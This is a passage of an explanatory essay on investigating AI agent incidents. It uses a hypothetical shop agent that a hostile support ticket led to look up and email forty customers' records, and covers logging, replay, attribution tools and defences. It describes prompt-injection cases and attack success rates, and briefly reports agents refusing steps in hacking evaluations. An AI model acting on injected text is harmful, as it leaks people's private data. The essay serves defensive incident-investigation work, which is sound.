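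### Reading the logs

Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues argue in *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* that an agent's final score can hide dangerous actions along the way. The shop's agent apologised about the sofa and closed the ticket, so a weekly report of closed tickets would have counted the leak as a success. Somebody has to read the logs, but a busy agent produces far more than anyone can read in full.

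The guide by Dubois and colleagues, most of whom work at the UK AI Security Institute, is mainly about evaluations, but much of it applies to incidents. They advise analysts to start by writing down the question, the model's settings, the scaffolding, the tools and the prompts, and then to read some transcripts by hand before automating anything. Reading perhaps five turns before and after a suspicious moment can be more useful than reading the whole run.

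Their example shows why reading by hand comes first. They ran agents on 40 hacking exercises, ten times each, and the scores were surprisingly low. By reading transcripts, they found that the agent sometimes refused to take a key step because it considered it too dangerous. They then searched the logs for words such as "dangerous" and "sorry", which found a few refusals but missed others that were worded differently. The shop's phrase filter failed for the same reason, and a phrase search of the shop's logs after the leak would probably do no better.

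A language model can scan logs for meaning as well as for particular words, though Dubois and colleagues say that such scanners work best with human oversight and validation. The results from Yun and colleagues suggest asking for the record behind every link the model reports. Logs of an injection include the hostile text, so a model that reads them is exposed to it just as the original agent was, and should have no tools that could do harm.

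Analysts often remove incomplete runs before starting an analysis, which makes sense when they are comparing scores. In a leak investigation, this can discard the evidence, because a run that crashed halfway may be the one that sent the data.

### How long to keep private data

A full log of the shop's run would contain a second copy of the forty customers' records, and anyone who broke into the log archive could take them without prompt injection. Companies that keep complete logs for investigators therefore have another store of private data to protect.

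Ezell and colleagues recommend that developers and deployers store complete logs by default for a set period and extend that period if an investigation begins. They suggest longer periods when incidents are more likely or would be more serious, such as for agents that make purchases from a user's account. They report that in 2025 Anthropic kept inputs and outputs for 30 days by default, and for up to two years when it detected a violation of its usage policies. They also report that Anthropic and OpenAI offered approved customers zero-retention agreements, under which the companies stored nothing by default unless the law required it.

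Thirty days of retention would have been enough for the furniture shop, which learned of its leak after 11 days. It would have been tight for Cline, where 20 days passed between the hostile issue and the rogue release, and many leaks take longer to surface. Ezell and colleagues acknowledge that a thorough investigation may be impossible with zero retention. They add that strict rules about which customers qualify for zero retention could reduce some incidents, such as misuse. Those rules would help little with prompt injection, because the approved customer is the victim.

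A zero-retention agreement binds only the model's provider. The shop could still save what its own scaffolding sent and received, although it might not be able to get reasoning the provider never showed it. In practice, a company that signs such an agreement becomes responsible for keeping the evidence.

Lawsuits give companies another reason to keep fewer records. Office 365 for IT Pros reports a warning from the law firm Redgrave that if a record shows Copilot opening a file for an employee, the other side in a lawsuit could demand that file, even if Copilot opened it only briefly during a search.

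Some arrangements reduce the conflict. For live systems with sensitive data, OpenTelemetry recommends storing prompts and responses separately and putting only a reference to them in the trace, so that the engineers who monitor performance don't need access to the content. Companies can also redact the logs. Dubois and colleagues list removing personal information as an ordinary part of preparing logs, and Ezell and colleagues suggest redacted logs for incident reports.

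But if the shop deleted every name and address, it would also delete the evidence of whose data leaked and where it went. It could instead replace each customer's name with a consistent label, such as "customer 17", and mark every field it withheld, as Yun and colleagues advise for edited copies. An analyst could then follow one person's record from the lookup to the email without learning who it was. The shop would still need a list matching labels to names so that it could warn the forty customers, and it would have to keep that list under tighter control.

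## Whether a failed run can be reproduced

Suppose the furniture shop kept a complete log, so its engineers have the exact context from which the agent looked up the forty customers. They rerun the agent from that context twice, and both times it apologises about the sofa and does nothing harmful. Those two runs are almost no evidence that the ticket didn't cause the original lookup.

### Why the same context gives different outputs

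A language model generates each token by sampling, which means choosing at random from weighted possibilities. The temperature setting controls how strongly the choice favours likely tokens. At temperature zero, the software always picks the most probable token, so the same context should give the same output.

Even with random sampling turned off, a model often gives different outputs for the same input. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) traces this variation to rounding. Computers store the numbers in a model's calculations with a limited number of digits, so the order of additions can change the total. With three significant digits, 1,000 + 4 rounds to 1,000, and adding another 4 gives 1,000 again. But adding the two fours first gives 1,000 + 8, which rounds to 1,010. A provider's server handles requests from many customers in batches, and its software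 orders the additions differently for different batch sizes. The output can therefore depend on how busy the server was, which customers can neither see nor control.

These differences are tiny and matter only when two tokens are nearly tied. But once one token changes, the model generates the rest of its answer from different text. The lab gave Qwen3-235B, an open-weight model, the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero and got 80 different answers. All 1,000 runs were identical for the first 102 tokens. At the 103rd, 992 runs began to give Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and the other 8 as "New York City". In an agent, one of the nearly tied tokens could start an apology and the other a database lookup.

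When the lab changed the software so that batch size no longer affected the order of additions, all 1,000 answers matched. The change slowed the software. In a test on a smaller model, 1,000 requests took 42 seconds instead of 26. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes a similar option in SGLang, a program for running models. A company that runs its own model can therefore choose repeatable output, but one that rents a model usually has to accept the provider's setup.

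Developers sometimes also fix the seed, a starting number that determines a program's random choices. *Replayable Financial Agents* (Khatchadourian, 2026) analysed 2,957 runs of agents on simulated financial tasks. Even when run locally at temperature zero with a fixed seed, GPT-OSS 20B reached the same decision in all eight runs on only 43 of 50 cases. Recorded settings can also be wrong. The study's logs listed temperature zero for the Claude models, but the requests had left the temperature out, so those models had run on the provider's default.

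### What has changed since the incident

A rerun also happens under different conditions. Chawla and Koul (2026), in *Chronicle*, point out that tools read data that has since changed, and that retries can alter how many times a step runs. When the furniture shop starts its investigation after eleven days, the lookup tool returns a different set of recent customers, and somebody may have restricted the email tool. If the agent keeps notes between runs, its memory now includes everything it has saved since the leak. A run in which the agent read a hostile web page is even harder to reproduce, because the page's owner can remove the text or show it only to AI agents.

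The provider may also have updated or withdrawn the model. Ezell and colleagues want developers to set up secure access programmes for investigators of severe cases, but a small shop is unlikely to get such access. The shop can rerun the ticket on the successor model to help it decide whether customers are still at risk, but it would learn little about why the old model leaked the records.

### Investigating from records

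Some developers conclude that investigators should rely on records of the original run. In *NovaFabric*, a report on the author's own recording tool, Seyedkazemi Ardebili (2026) argues that because providers keep changing their models, running an agent again is "a new experiment, not a reproduction". The tool saves each run as a directory of files, which the user can sign so that investigators can detect later tampering. It can repeat the run using the recorded model outputs and tool results, and by default it stops with an error if the program requests something that isn't in the record.

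Replaying a recorded decision can show whether new code around the model would have stopped the damage, but not why the model made the decision. Chawla and Koul's method, cut-point replay, takes some steps from the record and runs others live with new code. For the furniture shop, the record would supply the model's request to email forty customers' details to an outside address, and the revised email tool would receive that request in a test environment. The engineers could then test the new code without waiting for the model to make the same request again.

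Chawla and Koul tried this on six small incidents, including an email sent to too many people and a payment to a substituted account. In all six, the faulty code failed their tests and the corrected code passed. Both versions failed a simpler test that took every result from the record, because the corrected tool never ran. They then made 192 small changes to the corrected tools to see whether the tests would detect them. Of the 82 changes that affected behaviour on the recorded input, the tests caught 51, and none of the other 31 let the recorded unsafe action through.

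These results are encouraging but limited, because Chawla and Koul wrote the incidents, fixes and tests themselves and used a simulated model. Each test covers only one recorded input, so the shop's new email tool might block that attacker's address but still accept another attacker's.

A case at OpenAI illustrates the danger of closing a report because reviewers can't reproduce the problem. In *URGENT*, Uzonyi (2026) describes reporting that ChatGPT had displayed what looked like somebody else's private data. Reviewers closed the report as "Not reproducible", but later reopened it after an internal review confirmed a technical problem that "occurred only in narrow conditions". OpenAI paid a $2,000 reward but did not confirm that the data belonged to another user. No prompt injection was involved, although the report's title mentions one. Uzonyi infers that OpenAI checked its internal logs,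 but the company hasn't described its review.

### Rerunning many times

Other researchers accept the randomness and measure it by having the model repeat its decision many times from the same saved state and reporting how often each outcome occurs. *Causal Agent Replay* (Shah, 2026) takes this approach and reports a confidence interval for every effect.

An injection that fails once can succeed when it is tried again, so a single failed run doesn't show that an attack is ineffective. Staff at the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tried injections for five harmful tasks against an agent running on a 2024 Claude model (*Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, 2025). The average success rate was 57% on a single attempt and rose to 80% when they tried each attack 25 times.

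Suppose the furniture shop's ticket causes a leak in 5% of runs. The probability of seeing no leak in n independent reruns is 0.95ⁿ, which is about 60% for ten reruns. The engineers need 59 reruns to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one leak, because 59 is the smallest n for which 0.95ⁿ is no more than 0.05.

Investigators don't know the true leak rate, but they can use the reruns to put an upper limit on it. If n reruns produce no leak, the highest rate p compatible with that result, at 95% one-sided confidence, satisfies (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05. For two reruns, p = 1 − √0.05, or about 78%, because a ticket that leaked data 78% of the time would still produce two clean runs about one time in twenty.

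| Reruns, all without a leak | Chance of this result if the true rate is 5% | Highest rate compatible with this result |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 90% | 78% |
| 10 | 60% | 26% |
| 20 | 36% | 14% |
| 59 | 5% | 5% |
| 200 | less than 0.01% | 1.5% |

The same arithmetic applies to testing a fix. If the engineers add a warning to the system prompt, they have a 60% chance of seeing ten clean runs even if the warning does nothing. A rule in the email tool is much easier to check because they can test it directly with the recorded request.

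If any reruns leak data, the report should give a confidence interval as well as the rate. Three leaks in 60 reruns is a rate of 5%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 2% to 14%.

All of these figures hold only if the reruns are independent and the leak rate stays the same. Sixty reruns on one quiet night might all run under similar server conditions, and the provider could update the model halfway through. Engineers can reduce both problems by spreading the reruns over several days and recording the model version each time.

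At a leak rate of 5%, an attacker who submitted the ticket 14 times would have a better than even chance of getting the data. OpenAI's reward programme for safety problems accepts reports of data theft by prompt injection only if the behaviour can be reproduced at least half the time (OpenAI, 2026). That threshold probably keeps the number of reports manageable, but the furniture shop's ticket would fall far short of it. The shop shouldn't use a threshold like that to decide whether it has a problem.

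The shop may already have better evidence in its ticket database. If the attacker submitted the same paragraph twenty times before it worked, each submission was a trial on the original model with the real tools.

The shop should start with the record, because only a record can establish that the hostile paragraph was in the context when the agent looked up the customers. It should then use reruns to estimate the risk, because the record can't show whether the leak was a one-in-a-hundred accident or close to inevitable. The shop needs to know that before it decides whether a more resistant model would be worth paying for.

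### Exact replay and agreement in distribution

Before running anything, investigators have to decide what counts as the same result. In Khatchadourian's study, Claude Sonnet 4 reached the same decision in all three runs for 84% of cases on one set of tasks, but it called the same tools in the same order for only 26%. In one case it chose "quarantine" all three times but called the tool for alerting a human only once. At the furniture shop, the agent might look up forty customers in a rerun and then not send the email. The engineers should decide in advance whether that counts as a partial reproduction or a failure to reproduce.

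Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026), in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, distinguish two standards for reproducing a run. In an exact replay, the restored run continues identically to the original. Agreement in distribution requires only that each outcome be as likely from the restored state as from the original. If the shop's original state would lead to a leak 5% of the time, the restored state should too, though any single run may differ.

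How closely a rerun must match the original depends on the claim being tested. Showing that a particular run would not have leaked without the hostile paragraph requires exact replay. Showing that the paragraph raises the leak rate from zero to 5% requires only that reruns have the same distribution of outcomes as the original system. A company that rents its model may be able to support only the second kind of claim. When Pakhomov and Nijkamp repeated requests to a hosted model with the same seed, none of four comparable calls gave the same output, whereas all 34 did on a server they controlled. The hosted sample is very small, and the provider may have ignored the seed.

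### Identical snapshots that continued differently

Pakhomov and Nijkamp used a simulated environment called AgentCE-Bench to test whether restoring an identical copy of the saved state guarantees a faithful starting point, as an investigator might assume. They saved snapshots at 24 points, covering six kinds of task, two levels of difficulty and two stages of the run. A fixed script replaced the model and always chose the correct next step. The only randomness came from the tools, which were set to fail on either 5% or 20% of calls. The script retried after each failure.

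The researchers first checked the snapshots with the tool failures switched off. They restored five copies of each state and compared their hashes, short codes computed from the saved data that change if the data does. The copies matched in all 144 checks. The method also caught all 45 errors they introduced on purpose, so an engineer would have had good reason to trust it.

They then turned the failures on, started each restored process with the live run's seed, and compared what happened next. The table shows how many of the 24 states diverged.

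| Comparison | 5% tool failures | 20% tool failures |
|---|---|---|
| Two fresh runs with the same seed | 0 | 0 |
| State rebuilt by repeating the recorded steps, against the live run | 0 | 0 |
| Restored snapshot, against the live run | 9 | 20 |
| Five restored snapshots, against one another | 0 | 0 |
| Restored snapshot with the random stream's position, against the live run | 0 | 0 |

The five copies always agreed with one another but often disagreed with the run they were supposed to reproduce. A random number generator produces a fixed sequence from its seed, and the live run had already used part of that sequence when the researchers took the snapshot. The snapshot didn't record the position in the sequence, so every restored copy started again from the beginning. All five copies therefore had the same tool failures, which differed from those in the live run. They diverged from the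 live run about as often as they would have with unrelated random numbers, which would have produced roughly 11 and 20 divergences. Once the researchers saved and restored the position, every copy matched the live run.

The final grade did not change in any condition because the script retried each call until it succeeded. An engineer who compared only the outcomes would have concluded that the replay was perfect.

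### The proposed replay certificate

Pakhomov and Nijkamp argue that anyone who blames an agent's behaviour on something in its history should test that claim by changing the history and continuing from the same restored state. They say the result should come with a replay certificate, which is the measured rate at which restored runs agree with a separate reference run when nothing is changed. Those making the claim should fix the required rate beforehand, choose the standard their claim needs, and show that their check can detect a bad copy. Several earlier methods restore or rebuild a run and then change it, but Pakhomov and Nijkamp found none that reported this rate.

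This is a sensible demand, since the main finding shows that comparing copies with each other isn't enough. But the study only modestly supports applying it to leaks. The study didn't run a model, so it can't show whether a different pattern of tool failures would have changed an agent's decisions. The 24 states are not a random sample, so the 9 and 20 divergences don't indicate how often real snapshots go wrong. Pakhomov and Nijkamp also disclose that they added two of the comparisons after seeing some of the results.

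A certificate also applies only to what the researchers tested. Saving the random stream's position fixed this environment, but another system might depend on a clock or a cache that nobody saved. In a second environment, AppWorld, the software silently kept using copies of the database in memory instead of the restored files. Pakhomov and Nijkamp noticed only because they had checked the restored data.

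An incident investigator has only one original run. The shop could check an exact replay against its log of that run, but it can't estimate a leak rate from a single event. To show agreement in distribution, it would have to run the same agent repeatedly in a test environment, with and without restoring a snapshot, and compare the leak rates. It would be better to do this before an incident, while the original model is still available.

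### Tools that act on the outside world

The engineers can't safely use the shop's real tools for these reruns. If they ran the ticket 60 times with the working email tool and the agent leaked the records in three of those runs, the attacker would receive forty customers' details three more times. They need a simulated mail server that accepts messages without delivering them, and invented customer records.

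Software can help enforce this. When NovaFabric has no recorded result for a tool, it runs the tool live only if the operator has permitted that kind of effect, such as changing data or contacting an outside service. However, it reports network connections during a replay without blocking them, so the engineers should also cut off the test machine's internet access.

Simulating tool results makes the finding weaker. Recorded results work only as long as the agent repeats its original requests, as Khatchadourian notes. If the agent asks for a customer it didn't look up the first time, the simulator needs a rule for what to return. An error message might make the agent give up, which would lower the measured leak rate, while an invented record might make it continue. Invented data can also look artificial, and a model that recognises a test may behave differently.

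The shop should therefore claim only that the agent tried to email customer records to the outside address in 3 of 60 simulated reruns. This doesn't show that the ticket leaks data 5% of the time in normal use, because a real mail server might reject some of the messages and the real customer database might lead the agent to act differently.

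## Identifying the text that steered the agent

If reruns reproduce the leak, the furniture shop knows that the agent's full context can lead to it, but not which part was responsible. Suppose the agent had handled thirty tickets in one run. When it looked up the forty customers, its context would have held all thirty tickets, along with order records and the returns policy. Somebody might find the hostile paragraph by reading everything, but that would be harder after an attack like EchoLeak, where nothing in the hostile email's wording stood out.

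### Removing one passage at a time

The obvious test, called leave-one-out, is to remove a passage and see whether the output changes. If O is the output to be explained and C is the full context, the score of a passage T is

score(T) = P(O | C) − P(O | C without T),

where P(O | C) is the probability that the model produces O after reading C. A passage gets a high score if the output becomes much less likely without it.

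The test fails when either of two passages is enough to steer the agent on its own. Suppose the attacker had submitted the hostile paragraph in two tickets, and the model would look up the forty customers half the time whether it read one ticket or both. Removing either ticket leaves the probability at 50%, so each scores zero and an investigator would clear them both.

Scoring each passage alone solves that problem but can miss passages that only have an effect together. *TracLLM* (Wang, Zou and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a model that reads "Alice is taller than Bob" and "Bob is taller than Charlie" and concludes that Alice is taller than Charlie, which neither sentence supports alone. Shapley values handle both problems by averaging a passage's effect over many combinations of the others, but in a long context this takes a large number of model calls.

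### TracLLM

TracLLM cuts the number of calls by testing groups of passages. To find the five passages most responsible for an output among 200, it would work as follows:

1. Divide the context into eight groups of 25 passages.
2. Score each group by its effect on the probability of the output.
3. Keep the five groups with the highest scores and discard the rest.
4. Split each remaining group in half, and repeat the scoring and discarding until five single passages remain.

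TracLLM can score groups of passages using leave-one-out, testing each group alone, or Shapley values. It can also run the search with each method and keep each passage's highest score. When it uses Shapley values, it averages only roughly the largest fifth of a group's measured effects, because a passage that matters only alongside another has little effect in most combinations.

Wang and colleagues prove that, with Shapley values, the search finds every responsible passage in two idealised cases: when the output appears only if all of those passages are present, and when it appears if any one of them is. The proof assumes that a given context always or never produces the output, so it doesn't cover a ticket that causes a leak in 5% of runs.

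TracLLM normally needs the model's probability for the original output, which many commercial providers don't reveal. A variant for closed models instead compares the wording of new outputs with that of the original.

For the injection tests, the researchers inserted an instruction to give a wrong answer at five random places in a long document. They split the document into 100-word passages and checked which ones each method flagged as the cause of the model's answer. The table shows the results for stories averaging about 18,000 words, with Llama 3.1 8B as the model. Precision is the share of flagged passages that contained the instruction, and recall is the share of passages containing the instruction that the method flagged.

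| Method | Precision | Recall | Seconds per output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out | 0.21 | 0.18 | 464 |
| Each passage alone | 0.95 | 0.83 | 5 |
| Shapley values, estimated | 0.71 | 0.63 | 1,043 |
| TracLLM | 0.96 | 0.84 | 645 |

Leave-one-out did badly because removing one copy of the instruction still left four others. Testing each passage alone did almost as well as TracLLM in less than a hundredth of the time, and the two methods were equally accurate on the other two sets of documents. The experiment favored testing passages alone, because each copy could produce the wrong answer by itself. The shop should therefore test each ticket alone first, and use TracLLM if no single ticket makes the lookup likely.

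### AttnTrace

Three of the same researchers were among the developers of a faster method, which Wang, Geng and colleagues (2025), in *AttnTrace*, describe. It uses attention weights, numbers inside a model that indicate how strongly each token draws on each earlier token. AttnTrace works in four steps:

1. Pick a random subset of the passages, and run the model on the instruction, those passages and the output to be explained.
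2. For each token in a passage, average the attention it receives from the output, across all parts of the model that compute attention.
3. Score the passage by averaging only its highest-scoring tokens. Attention tends to collect on a few tokens, such as full stops, and the rest add noise.
4. Repeat with other random subsets, and average the scores.

The random subsets address the same problem that makes leave-one-out fail. When several passages are each enough to steer the agent, the model's attention spreads across them and each one looks less important. A smaller subset is likely to contain fewer of these passages, so each one in it looks more important.

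AttnTrace took about 10 seconds per output, while TracLLM took more than 100. On one set of questions, AttnTrace's precision and recall were both 0.95, compared with 0.80 for TracLLM. The attacker in that test planted false documents in a database rather than injecting instructions, but Wang and colleagues report that AttnTrace can also trace injected instructions.

AttnTrace needs access to the model's internals. For a closed model, the AttnTrace paper suggests using an open one such as Llama 3.1 8B as a stand-in, but the scores then describe what the stand-in attended to. Even with the original model, a high attention score doesn't show that the output would have changed without the passage. An investigator could use AttnTrace to shortlist passages, then remove them together and run the agent again to see whether the output changes.

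### PromptLocate

*PromptLocate* (Jia, Liu and colleagues, 2025) looks for injected text without tracing what produced the output. It splits a document wherever the meaning shifts sharply from one word to the next, then adds segments one at a time, from the beginning, until a detector flags an injected instruction. The detector is a model instructed to repeat a secret key. If it fails, something in the text has probably interfered. PromptLocate sets aside the segment that triggered the detector and repeats the search until the remainder passes. Finally, it checks the text after each instruction for material that doesn't fit the rest of the document, because an attacker may also supply data for the instruction to work on.

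This needs no access to the model that leaked the data. It can also work when the model didn't carry out the injected task, a case where Jia and colleagues found attribution scores less informative. But finding an injected instruction doesn't show that the agent acted on it. The shop's tickets would also be a hard test, because genuine customers make many requests in them, such as "please send a replacement".

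### From single answers to agents

In the main tests of TracLLM and AttnTrace, a model reads a long text and answers one question, whereas an agent makes a series of decisions. By the time the shop's agent wrote its email, the context also held its decision to look up forty customers and any reasons it had given. If an investigator removed the ticket at that point, the agent might still send the email because of that earlier decision and reasoning, and the ticket would appear to have had little influence. The investigator should therefore start with the lookup, the first action that no ordinary ticket would require.

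Two defences released in 2026 apply attribution to agents' tool calls as they happen. Kim, Parmar and colleagues (2026), in *CausalArmor*, use leave-one-out whenever an agent proposes a consequential action, such as sending a message. For the user's request and each piece of outside text X, the software calculates

Δ(X) = [log P(action | C) − log P(action | C without X)] / number of tokens in the action.

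By default, the software flags any outside text that scores higher than the user's request. Another model then removes instructions from that text, the software hides the agent's later reasoning, and the agent decides again. When Kim and colleagues left the reasoning visible, the average attack success rate rose from 0.29% to 1.75%, which supports the concern about the agent's own notes.

CausalArmor calculates the scores with a smaller open model. In a test where an attacker could read the conversation and adapt to it, the defence cut attack success against Gemini 3 Pro from 89% to 4%, while the share of ordinary tasks completed fell from 74% to 71%. CausalArmor acknowledges that influence spread thinly over several passages could in theory escape detection. It uses "causal" only to mean the effect of removing text.

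*AttriGuard* (He, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) keeps the outside text but weakens the commands in it. Before each tool call, a model rewrites the text, for example changing "You should send the report" to "The text states that the report should be sent". The agent then decides again using the same past actions and the rewritten text. If it makes an identical call, the call goes ahead. If it no longer calls the same tool, the software blocks the original call. If it calls the same tool with different details, another model decides whether to allow the original call.

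This is a better test than deletion for many investigations, because deleting a ticket also deletes the order number that the agent needs. AttriGuard stopped every attack in four fixed sets on the AgentDojo benchmark. When attackers could study its responses and revise their text up to 200 times, they succeeded in 6.6% of cases with Gemini 2.5 Flash and 9.8% with Llama 3.3 70B. Every successful attack aimed to make the agent visit a website, which could pass for part of the user's task.

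AgentWatcher (2026), from the researchers who built TracLLM, has a model judge the most influential text against written rules. *Influence Is Not Authority* (Ahad, Hossain and colleagues, 2026) reports a test of an agent on 200 tasks containing injections. AgentWatcher cut attack success from 16% to zero, but it also cut task completion from 60% to 28%.

### Influence and authority

When a user asks an agent to pay the bill in a file, the agent has to take the account number from the file. If an investigator removed the file, the agent would no longer make the payment, so the file would get a high attribution score even though the user had authorised the payment and nobody had attacked anything.

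Ahad and colleagues tested whether attribution scores can tell these apart. They built 24 cases involving payments, emails, calendar invitations and additions to a Slack workspace. In one version of a payment case, the user asks the agent to pay Alice and supplies her account number. In another, the agent gets the same number from a legitimate banking tool. The user authorizes the same payment in both versions, so only the source of the number differs. A third version sends the money to Mallory, whom the user never mentioned.

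CausalArmor's code was not available, so the researchers rebuilt its score from the published description and calculated it with Llama and Gemma. When a required detail, such as the account number, came from a tool, the score moved towards "attack" in all 24 cases with both models. The average shift was 1.18 with Llama and 1.01 with Gemma. Unauthorised actions scored closer to "attack" than authorised ones that relied on a tool, but only by an average of 0.53 and 0.46. The score therefore contains some information about attacks, but a harmless change of source shifted it more, on average, than a lack of authorisation did.

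No threshold separated the two kinds of action cleanly:

| Scoring model | Threshold | Authorised actions flagged | Unauthorised actions flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | CausalArmor's default | 30 of 48 | 36 of 48 |
| Llama | No false alarms | 0 of 48 | 12 of 48 |
| Gemma | CausalArmor's default | 35 of 48 | 44 of 48 |
| Gemma | No false alarms | 0 of 48 | 18 of 48 |

AttriGuard blocked 47.1% of authorised actions and 36.3% of unauthorised ones. The difference could be due to chance, but the result gives no sign that AttriGuard blocks unauthorised actions more often. Its final check blocked 85% of the unauthorised actions it examined, compared with 66% of the authorised ones. But actions skipped this check when the agent made exactly the same call after the rewriting, which happened with 57.5% of unauthorised actions and only 29.2% of authorised ones.

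### What defenders of attribution can reply

AttriGuard, which He and colleagues published five months before this objection, anticipated part of it. They exclude tasks in which the user lets outside text fully determine an action, such as "complete the to-do list in this file". They argue that the attribution is correct in such cases but can't establish whether the file is genuine. That answer covers a user who hands over the whole decision, but not the payment to Alice, where the user chose the recipient and needed only a number.

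These systems can be useful without measuring authority. Ahad and colleagues also ran AttriGuard on 14 complete tasks in which outside text contradicted the user. The unauthorised result they were testing for occurred in 17 of 70 runs without the defence and 2 of 70 with it. They had expected users to lose more of their authorised results with AttriGuard under these conditions, but the data suggested the opposite. Their 24 cases were built to depend on outside details, and the researchers supplied the unauthorised actions themselves, so the percentages don't show how often either defence would err in normal use.

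False alarms may also do little harm in a defence. In the rebuilt version of CausalArmor, 18 of 26 harmless decisions triggered the cleaning step, which added about 2.4 seconds on average and didn't necessarily spoil the task. A mistake in a postmortem is more harmful, because the shop might accuse an innocent customer and leave the real attack route open.

### What a postmortem may claim

If removing the hostile paragraph makes the lookup less likely, the shop can call the paragraph a contributing factor. But 3 leaks in 60 reruns with the paragraph and none in 60 without it would be weak evidence, because all three leaks would fall in the first group about 12% of the time even if the paragraph made no difference. With 10 leaks in 200 reruns with the paragraph and none in 200 without it, that chance falls below 0.1%.

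In the postmortem, the engineers should state which output they are explaining, which model produced the scores, and what replaced the removed text. If several tickets contain similar wording, the engineers should remove them together as well as one at a time.

No score can show that the paragraph was an attack or that the agent exceeded its authority. A genuine customer's order number would also score highly, because the agent can't look up the order without it. To establish authority, the investigator has to compare the action with what the developer asked the agent to do and what the person who wrote the ticket was entitled to request. The shop could write:

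> The agent looked up other customers and tried to email their records in 10 of 200 simulated reruns with this paragraph in the ticket, and in none of 200 without it. The paragraph therefore contributed to the leak. The action was also unauthorised, because the agent's job was to answer a complaint about a late delivery and the person who submitted the ticket had no right to other customers' records.

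## Identifying the step and the code where it went wrong

The furniture shop can change what its agent does after reading a hostile paragraph in a ticket, even though it can't stop strangers from putting one there. To make that change, the engineers need to know which of the agent's steps went wrong and, in some systems, which line of code let the hostile text in.

The agent went wrong before it sent the email that leaked the data, because it had already looked up the forty customers by then. Shah describes a similar case, in which a support agent reads a message containing an injected demand for a refund. The agent looks up the order, decides to pay, calls the refund tool and writes a polite confirmation. The call to the refund tool moves the money, but the agent decided to pay one step earlier.

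Suppose, with invented figures, that the shop's agent leaks data in 5% of runs continued from just after it reads the ticket, 90% of runs continued from just after the lookup, and 100% of runs continued from just after it sends the email. The lookup then raised the probability of a leak by 85 percentage points, and the email raised it by 10. An investigator can't learn these probabilities from the log, which would list the same steps in the same order whatever they were.

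### Judging a transcript

The easiest way to find the step where a run went wrong is to have a person or a language model read the log and identify it. Who&When, a 2025 benchmark, tests models on this task using failed runs in which people have marked the decisive error, the earliest step at which a correct action would have turned the failure into a success. The best method at the time found that step in only about 14% of runs.

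Newer models do better. *CatchBench* (2026) reports results for eleven models on 126 of the runs, and eight of the models named the right step between 33% and 45% of the time. In *ReCast*, Jin, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna by giving it either the whole log at once or one step at a time. They also trained their own system, which scores each step using a language model's internal activations. Their tests included *Who&When Pro* (2026), a much larger successor to the benchmark. Its 12,326 failed runs were each made by replaying a successful run up to some point and then planting one error.

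| Runs | Random guess | GPT-5.6 Luna, whole log | GPT-5.6 Luna, step by step | ReCast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who&When, algorithm-generated | 16.4% | 27.4% | 32.0% | 45.4% |
| Who&When, handcrafted | 5.8% | 18.4% | 19.0% | 33.3% |
| Who&When Pro, text only | 25.7% | 33.3% | 63.6% | 91.4% |

*Auditing Failure Attribution* (Xu and Gao, 2026) gives a reason to doubt that the high scores in the last row would carry over to real failures. The benchmark's builders plant an error by adding an instruction to the agent's prompt at one step. In one set of runs, where the agent plays a text game, its written reasoning stops after that step. A rule that picks the last step with any reasoning, regardless of its content, is therefore right 99.7% of the time.

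Xu and Gao fine-tuned some judges on these runs. Those judges scored almost 100%, but lost between 31 and 99 points when Xu and Gao added reasoning to the later steps. Judges that weren't fine-tuned scored less than 60% and lost at most 9 points. ReCast trained on other runs from Who&When Pro but on none from the original benchmark, so its much lower scores on the original benchmark may have a similar explanation, although Xu and Gao didn't test it.

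Long runs are even harder. *DCFA* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports that accuracy on the original benchmark averaged about 15% for runs of ten steps and nearly zero for runs approaching a hundred.

A more basic problem is that someone reading finished runs can't tell a cause from something that merely accompanies it. Pakhomov and Nijkamp examined 9,199 successful attacks on agents in a safety benchmark and found that 84.9% had arrived in the response of an online service. This doesn't show that such responses are especially dangerous, because 84.6% of the labelled test cases delivered the attack that way. After adjusting for the type of attack, Pakhomov and Nijkamp could not tell whether service responses were more dangerous than local files.

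*Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* argues that many failures have several plausible causes, and that models seem bad at identifying the step where a run went wrong largely because the benchmarks accept only one answer. This fits the view that incidents have no single root cause. It also means that agreement with a human label is a poor test of a model used as a judge. A better test would measure how the agent's chance of success changed at the step the judge named.

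### Restarting failed runs

Shen, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures*, ran such a test on a coding agent that had failed to fix real software bugs. They rebuilt the state of each failed run at regular intervals by executing the recorded commands again. From each of these points they let the agent continue at least eight times, and used the project's own tests to see how often it succeeded. If V(t) is the probability of success after step t, the loss at that step is

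V(t − 1) − V(t).

The decisive step is the one with the largest loss in the agent's chance of success. On a failed run, these losses add up to the agent's chance of success at the start, so several steps can each account for part of the failure.

Four judges, including GPT-6 Astra, then read 47 failed runs and gave 188 answers. They named the decisive step in only 7 answers, an earlier step in 67, and a later one in 88. In the other 26, they found no mistake. A human annotator who read 30 of the runs found the decisive step in 2.

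This comparison is a little unfair to the judges. Shen and colleagues had asked them for the first mistake, which need not be the one that most reduced the agent's chance of success, and the exact position of the largest drop was uncertain in many runs. The researchers also tested 95 of the steps that judges had named directly, which avoids both problems. They ran at least 16 continuations from before and after each step, and in 64 cases the agent's chance of success didn't fall. Sixteen continuations can miss a small drop, but most of those 64 steps would still be hard to justify as correct answers, even on a benchmark that accepted several.

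The measurements were also more useful for deciding when to restart a run. The researchers calculated that abandoning a run at the point the measurements indicated and starting again would raise expected success from 44% to 57%, while doing so at the step a judge chose would lower it by 3 to 8 points.

The method takes a lot of compute, with an average of 331 continuations per failed run, and the researchers could rebuild only 70 of the 94 runs they tried. It also needs the original model. If the shop's provider has withdrawn that model, the engineers may only be able to read the log. A judge's answer is then a reasonable suggestion of where to look, but the shop shouldn't record it as a finding in the postmortem.

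### Causal Agent Replay

Shah's Causal Agent Replay, released in June 2026, applies the same idea to harmful outcomes such as refunds and leaks. It represents a run as

τ = [s₀, (a₁, o₁), (a₂, o₂), …, (aₙ, oₙ), y].

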